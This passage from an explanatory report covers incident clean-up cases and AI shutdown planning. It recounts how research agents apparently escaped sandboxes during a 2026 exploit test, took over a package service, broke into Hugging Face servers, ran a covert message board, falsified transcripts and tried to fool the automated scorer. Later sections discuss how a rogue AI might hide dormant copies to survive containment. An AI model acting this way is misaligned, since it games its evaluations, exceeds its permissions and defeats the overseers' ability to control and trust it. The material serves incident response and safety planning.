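CISA nevertheless told organisations not to unplug devices without its direction. Unplugging a device before checking it could have destroyed evidence of an intruder. SecurityWeek gives agencies' deadlines as 24 April for checking devices and 30 April for the hard reset. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, similarly told cloud providers to look for signs of compromise, install the new patches by 24 April if they found none, and physically unplug the devices by 29 April.

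### Cyclops Blink

Cyclops Blink turned WatchGuard firewalls and ASUS routers into a botnet, a group of infected devices that an intruder controls remotely. The US and British governments described it publicly on 23 February 2022 and attributed it to Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence. The malware survived restarts and ordinary firmware updates. The intruders controlled thousands of infected devices through a smaller number of infected WatchGuard firewalls.

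WatchGuard released detection and removal tools on the same day, but it could not make owners use them. According to the US Justice Department, most of the originally infected devices were still infected in mid-March. On 18 March a court authorised the FBI to act on the controllers remotely.

The FBI connected to the controllers it had identified, copied the malware, deleted it and closed the ports Sandworm had used to manage them. It also collected their serial numbers, but the Justice Department said the FBI did not search the owners' networks. The department announced on 6 April that the operation had removed the malware from every remaining controller the FBI had identified.

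The FBI did not remove the malware from the thousands of other infected devices. Sandworm could no longer direct them without the controllers, but their owners still had to remove the malware by following WatchGuard's or ASUS's instructions. Owners of the controllers also had to secure the settings themselves and install corrected software, because restarting a firewall could reopen the ports that the FBI had closed.

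The operation removed Cyclops Blink from the controllers and contained it on the other infected devices, but it did not stop people from using the malware again. Sophos' *"Eye" spy* describes an upgraded version used in attacks on Cisco devices that manage firewalls.

### Authority, spares and time

| | Barracuda | Cisco | Cyclops Blink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act | Barracuda could patch remotely, but only advise customers to replace devices | CISA could give orders to civilian federal agencies | The FBI could clean the controllers with a court's permission |
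| Finding the devices | Barracuda could notify customers through the appliance itself | Agencies had to find their own devices and list them | The FBI identified the controllers, and other owners had to check for themselves |
| Replacements | Barracuda supplied them | Owners of unsupported models had to move to newer ones | WatchGuard's remedy did not require them |
| Time | The FBI was still urging replacement three months after the patch | Intruders returned to one agency about six months after the first order | About six weeks for the controllers, and up to each owner for the rest |

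CISA's directive did not cover the military, the intelligence agencies or private companies, although CISA encouraged others to follow it. Even at the agencies it covered, CISA depended on staff to know which firewalls they owned and which version each was running. An AI company has an advantage because it can order work on its own servers without asking a court and should already have a list of them. It has less control over servers it rents, where the cloud provider would have to do much of the work.

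Removal also took much longer than the deadlines suggest. CISA's first order gave agencies one day to copy memory and five to disconnect old hardware, but the malware stayed on one agency's firewall for months after both deadlines. A company should therefore plan for a second round of clean-up after investigators learn more about the intruder.

### When rewriting was enough

An ordinary update alone was not a reliable fix in any of the three cases, but only Barracuda told owners to replace every compromised device.

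Reinstalling the software was the recommended remedy where investigators had identified the malware and the maker had a clean copy and a workable way to install it. Cisco's corrected software could remove the altered start-up firmware because Cisco had extracted that firmware from infected firewalls and studied it. For FIRESTARTER, Cisco advised installing a clean system rather than buying a new firewall. WatchGuard's instructions for Cyclops Blink also let owners keep their hardware.

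Cisco's software fix for the older firewalls removes the alteration that Cisco saw in this campaign, so it might miss a different one. The software also runs its check on the suspect device itself, so an owner with reason to expect an unusual implant would need to read the chip with separate equipment or replace the device.

CISA ordered agencies to disconnect many old firewalls permanently, but this is weak evidence that infected hardware must be discarded. The order applied to devices that had passed the check for compromise. CISA wanted them disconnected because Cisco would soon stop supporting them, so they could not receive future updates. The lack of Secure Boot made these models easier to alter, but CISA did not say that altered firmware was impossible to repair.

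Barracuda's decision is the clearest example of replacing devices for lack of proof that they were clean. Nobody has publicly shown that a compromised gateway was impossible to clean. But to trust repaired gateways, Barracuda would have had to rule out malware on hundreds of devices in other companies' offices while the intruders were still changing it, and sending new appliances was simpler.

Even replacing the appliance was not a complete fix, because an owner who then restores the old settings may also restore the intruder's access. The malware in Barracuda's settings backup and Cisco's advice to replace every password and key both point to this risk. CISA specifically warned Barracuda customers who had managed their gateways with powerful company-wide accounts, because an intruder could use stolen credentials elsewhere on the network.

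### Why an AI server is a harder choice

Barracuda could afford to give away several hundred email gateways, but AI hardware is far more expensive. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC in March 2024 that a GPU from its Blackwell generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000. The B300 is a Blackwell GPU, so at that price the eight GPUs in one server would cost $240,000 to $320,000, not including the processors, memory and network cards. Replacing the GPUs in 1,000 servers would cost $240 million to $320 million.

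Huang's figure was an early estimate, and actual prices vary because NVIDIA sells most of these chips as part of larger systems. Prices would have to be many times lower before a company could treat a GPU server like a small appliance.

Replacements may also take months to arrive. In February 2024, UBS analysts estimated that the wait for an H100, an earlier NVIDIA GPU, had fallen to three or four months, from eight to eleven months in late 2023. The wait for a B300 may differ with supply and demand, but a company cannot assume that thousands of spare GPUs will be available after an incident.

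The B300's high price makes careful inspection much more worthwhile. A technician paid $200 an hour who spent ten minutes on each of its 21 firmware entries could inspect one for $700, a tiny fraction of the price of its GPUs. Hard-to-reach chips would raise the cost, but a company could spend far more on inspection and still save money.

Leaving a server idle is also cheaper than discarding it. At the rental prices in the self-replication experiment, eight H100s would cost about $43,000 to $69,000 to rent for 90 days. A B300 would probably rent for more, but even at twice the price, the rent lost during a three-month quarantine would be less than the cost of new GPUs. Ordering new GPUs would not necessarily avoid the delay.

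A company can deal with a server's components separately. It could replace the drives and the BMC module, which cost far less than the GPUs, with parts it has reason to trust. It could then rewrite the remaining firmware and use attestation to check the GPUs before reconnecting the server.

Scrapping the GPUs would make sense if investigators found an implant in them that nobody could remove, or if the company could not get reliable evidence about their firmware and a mistake would be disastrous. The second case is harder to judge because the company would have to weigh a known cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars per server against a risk that nobody can yet measure.

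## Switching off an AI, from one cluster to the whole internet

A company unsure whether to scrap its GPU servers can switch them off while it investigates. Shutting down even a single cluster is harder than it sounds, and the task is much harder if copies of the AI may be running on other people's computers.

### What "off" means for a server

An operator can stop the program, shut down the operating system or cut the power. Stopping the program halts the model but leaves everything else on the server running. Shutting down the operating system stops most of the rest, but not the BMC, which runs until someone unplugs the server.

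Cutting the electricity supply to a whole data centre may not stop its servers for some time, because it has batteries for short power cuts and usually generators for long ones. To cut the power to a group of racks, staff have to open the switches between the batteries and those racks. They should be able to do this by hand, in case the AI has access to the building's control systems.

Servers can also come back on by themselves, because many have a setting that starts them when power returns. In a cluster, scheduling software such as Kubernetes keeps a list of the programs that should be running. If a server stops responding, Kubernetes can automatically restart its programs on another one. Unplugging a server might therefore move a rogue agent instead of stopping it, so an operator also has to take the agent off the list.

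Even a complete power cut leaves stored weights intact and credentials working. It also destroys any evidence in memory, which is why CISA wanted compromised Cisco firewalls left on. An AI server has far more memory to save than a firewall. Copying the 4.3 TB in a B300 server to isolated storage would take about six minutes at 100 Gbit/s, if the company had a tool that could read it all. If the company is sure it has completely disconnected the server, it makes sense to copy the memory before cutting the power. If the agent might still be able to reach other machines, losing the evidence is probably less harmful than leaving the server on.

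### OpenAI's first clean-up

In July 2026, OpenAI agents acting without permission hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's attempt to remove them took two rounds and is unusually well documented.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models ran without the safeguards OpenAI gives its public models. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. They could still fetch software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself.

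According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June. They created their own account, added plugins that let them run commands, and used the service as a message board. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. On 5 July, responders found the unauthorised account and plugins, took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online early on 6 July, after OpenAI had removed a login that many agents shared and blocked the weak points it knew about. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

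Agents reached the internet by another route just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

The rebuild had cleared the old message board and shut off the agents' administrator access. But OpenAI then started new agents from the same research model, gave them the same test and let them use the same kind of service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

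The research model had also trained during the weeks when agents had a message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI found that the model's training had reinforced some complex forms of cheating, which may have made it more likely to cheat during the test. Anything the model learned this way was in its weights, so rebuilding a server could not remove it.

### The second clean-up

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

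The attack slowed on 12 July, before OpenAI knew about it. By then, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every main coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents had also found little that would help them trick the scorer. Individual agents did not last long, but they left notes, files and credentials that others could use.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

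On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the model used this material to create a new administrator credential. The leftover files gave the agents a way back in, so they "did not need to maintain a persistent implant", as OpenAI notes.

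An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and its containment measures continued for ten days.

| July 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19–20 | Stopped the ExploitGym runs, reimaged the machines it knew were compromised, and began rebuilding the affected cluster, database and storage |
| 20 | Ended six programs that agents had started, disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts |
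| 20 | Blocked ExploitGym from running and, at first, denied all outgoing network access to research sandboxes |
| By 23 | Reported that it had shut down all work using the research model's family, and locked down the weights |
| 25 | Stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 | Shut down one more version from the same family, which had been getting little traffic |

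The last entry shows how long a search for copies can take. OpenAI needed nine days from the start of containment to find and shut down that version, even though it had full authority over its own computers and strong reason to be thorough.

Preserving evidence also helped. The agents had been storing files in an account belonging to a user of another company's service. OpenAI saved those files before removing them, found Hugging Face credentials among them and contacted Hugging Face. The two companies then realized they were investigating the same incident. If OpenAI had deleted the files immediately, the companies might have taken longer to make the connection.

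Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials, some only as a precaution. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which relays details from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The agents had scattered code from the test across Hugging Face's systems, and staff struggled to tell it from real malware. They rebuilt systems when they were unsure, much as Barracuda had chosen to replace its gateways.

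Hugging Face also needed an AI to investigate the attack, because its records contained more than 17,000 events. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. A company that shuts down its own models to contain a rogue agent could lose its best tool for investigating that agent, unless it has a separate model ready.

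### Whether a copy remained

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face mentions inspecting firmware in its account of the clean-up. If they didn't inspect it, that may have been reasonable, because the agents' known footholds were in accounts, plugins, credentials and cluster software, and at least part of OpenAI's affected environment ran on a public cloud, where the provider normally maintains the firmware. Even so, nobody has published evidence that the firmware was uncompromised.

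OpenAI is more specific about the weights. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI later moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed copies from their original locations. These measures dealt with the copies OpenAI knew about. In describing its response, OpenAI did not address whether agents had sent any weights elsewhere.

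Some people who follow AI safety demanded that OpenAI prove no copy was running on somebody else's computer. They accepted that such a copy was unlikely, but argued that the company should have to rule one out after every escape, as firms in other dangerous industries must show that their products are safe. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including releasing details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

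The main reply was that the weights and the sandboxes are almost certainly on separate servers. AI companies generally run a model on one group of machines and the code that its agents write on another. An agent that escapes from its sandbox would still have to break into the first group to copy the weights, and companies guard that group more closely, often with limits on outgoing data.

OpenAI's account fits this reply fairly well. The cluster that agents took over on 19 July supported the virtual machines in which they ran code. But agents also gained access to a service that stored passwords and keys, so an outsider cannot be sure how far they could have gone.

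OpenAI's logs might settle the matter, although critics asked whether agents could have tampered with them. The concern has some basis, because in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found parts that agents had falsified. The changes were all small, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. Outgoing traffic records kept by separate network equipment would be better evidence, and OpenAI could show them to an outside reviewer without publishing them.

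Another objection was that an agent might not need the weights, because a program on an outside computer could use a stolen credential to keep sending requests to the model on OpenAI's servers. The shutdown of the research model prevents this for as long as it lasts, even if some stolen credentials are never found.

No independent investigator has publicly confirmed that the clean-up was complete. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the review by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned repairs.

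### Containment before eradication

If a copy had escaped and begun to spread, as in METR's rogue replication scenario, OpenAI could not have shut it down alone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) proposes a plan for such an emergency. The plan covers incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible.

Gruetzemacher's plan has two steps. Containment cuts the AI off from what it needs in order to operate, which may include data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. "Threat neutralization", his term for eradication, comes next and has to succeed before anyone lifts the restrictions. Otherwise the AI may resume where it left off.

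The appropriate kind of containment depends on whether the AI is working against people. An adversary adapts, so Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each of which stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is over. For an accident, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when share prices collapse. He divides both kinds of response into three classes:

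| Class | Disruption it justifies | Against an adversary | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
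| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Turning off power and production | Shutdowns across several countries |

The OpenAI incident would probably be Class 0 at most, because the companies ended it without restricting anyone else's infrastructure. It is harder to say whether it was adversarial or accidental. It looks like an accident because nobody had planned for the agents to coordinate, but the agents knowingly worked around security controls. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the categories can overlap. His framework doesn't cover detecting or verifying an incident, although responders would need to do both to choose the right class.

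Gruetzemacher's main worry about eradication is dormant copies. Before containment begins, an AI might hide its weights in pieces on many people's devices and leave behind a loader, a small program that would restart it when the news suggests that restrictions are easing. He concedes that a model spread out in this way could be extremely slow, but it would have learned from its first attempt.

He suggests that data centres restart in a "safe mode" after an incident, so that staff can run checks before returning to normal work. The safe mode would itself need an outside check, such as attestation.

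He considers leaving some or all of the containment in place indefinitely the only "surefire" method. Replacing the network and computing hardware would give "nearly complete confidence", but he doubts any society would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival.

Replacing hardware on that scale would be far harder than it was for Barracuda. The factories that make new computers need electricity and networks, which the containment measures might have shut down. New hardware would remove any copy of the AI hidden in the old firmware, but a dormant copy is more likely to be an ordinary file, and it could be hidden in the backups people would use to get their data back.

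### Three ways to act on the whole world

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do at short notice without other countries' help. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is an imminent and catastrophic threat. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so his pessimistic conclusions do not apply to them.

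The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. The resulting electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics on the ground by creating sudden high voltages in wires and other conductors. Near the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna could pick up 500 volts.

Each detonation would produce a pulse of at least three-quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 detonations (15,000,000 ÷ 100,000).

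For this to make sense, he argues, four assumptions would have to hold:

- The pulse would damage enough of the equipment that the AI needs. Nobody can be sure of this without trying it, and a windowless building with metal siding could cut the field's strength to a tenth.
- The United States would have enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them.
- The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and fight back.
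- Other nuclear powers would not mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold. If the authorities knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power to that data centre or region with much less harm. If they did not, they would destroy electronics almost blindly, and the AI might return from a backup.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, though still very harmful, since hospitals, banks and power companies rely on it. Vermeer considers three places to interrupt it:

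| Target | What a shutdown would have to reach | Why an AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, which directs traffic between networks | Nearly all of the largest network operators, most of them probably outside the United States | It could set up routes through smaller networks |
| The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, 9 of them with US headquarters | It could use the numerical addresses directly |
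| Physical connections | More than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables | Private links and satellites would still work |

Vermeer thinks the domain name system might be the most practical target, because the only three root server operators based outside the United States are in friendly countries (Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan). But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI also needs the system much less than people do, since it exists mainly because people find names easier to remember than numbers.

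Physical disconnection would be harder to evade but would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables could probably disrupt most internet traffic. Some traffic would still get through, and a rogue AI might need only a little.

None of these shutdowns would delete any copies of the AI. They could slow its spread and make it harder for copies to work together, but people would then have to find and remove the copies without the internet.

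The remaining option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread quickly and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and remove it. Both are speculative, and people could lose control of them too. Gruetzemacher thinks a hunter would probably need as much freedom as the AI it was hunting. He sees such tools as more useful for eradicating a rogue AI after other measures have contained it.

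The two papers largely agree, but they are not independent. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, and his framework builds on Vermeer's work. Nobody has had to fight a highly capable AI, so outsiders can check the papers' estimates about networks and weapons more easily than their assumptions about what such an AI could do.

### Who could order a shutdown

An AI company's ability to stop a test helps only if someone uses it. OpenAI's responders could have stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June. In late May, a team there had already noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of those messages.

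OpenAI has since changed its rules. Staff should now pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building tools to stop tests if nobody responds, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

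Automatic shutdown makes most sense at this scale, because a false alarm would interrupt an experiment, which is less harmful than shutting down another company's servers. Gruetzemacher makes a similar case for circuit-breakers, and adds that a breaker should disconnect the AI if the breaker itself fails. He generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2, because a false alarm that turned off the electricity could kill people.

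A company has authority only over its own systems. OpenAI could stop its agents, but only Hugging Face could rebuild Hugging Face's servers. The agents had also used accounts on several other services. If they had kept running there after OpenAI switched off its own machines, OpenAI would have needed each provider's help to stop them.

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. The requirement would have covered only models under the developer's control, so it would not have helped with a copy that had escaped.

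Governments may have broader emergency powers. Section 706 of the US Communications Act allows the president to close wire communication facilities during a war or a threat of war. Congress wrote it long before the modern internet, and it is unclear whether a rogue AI with no foreign government behind it would count as a threat of war. Even a broad reading would not give the president legal authority over network operators in other countries, though Vermeer's scenarios assume that the United States could gain control of them.

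Gruetzemacher wants regulators to have the power to order emergency shutdowns across whole industries, and governments to agree in advance on how to disconnect networks that cross borders. More severe measures would need approval from higher-ranking officials. He also raises the possibility of a default plan in case nobody can reach the people in charge.

Other RAND researchers have worked on preparing those people. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) emphasises preparing organisations and coordinating among them, according to Gruetzemacher. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to diagnose the attack and recommend what the president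 should do.

An official with clear legal authority might still hesitate, because a mistaken shutdown could do enormous harm. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends protecting food, medicine and electricity supplies against a long loss of computers and networks. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew people could survive it.
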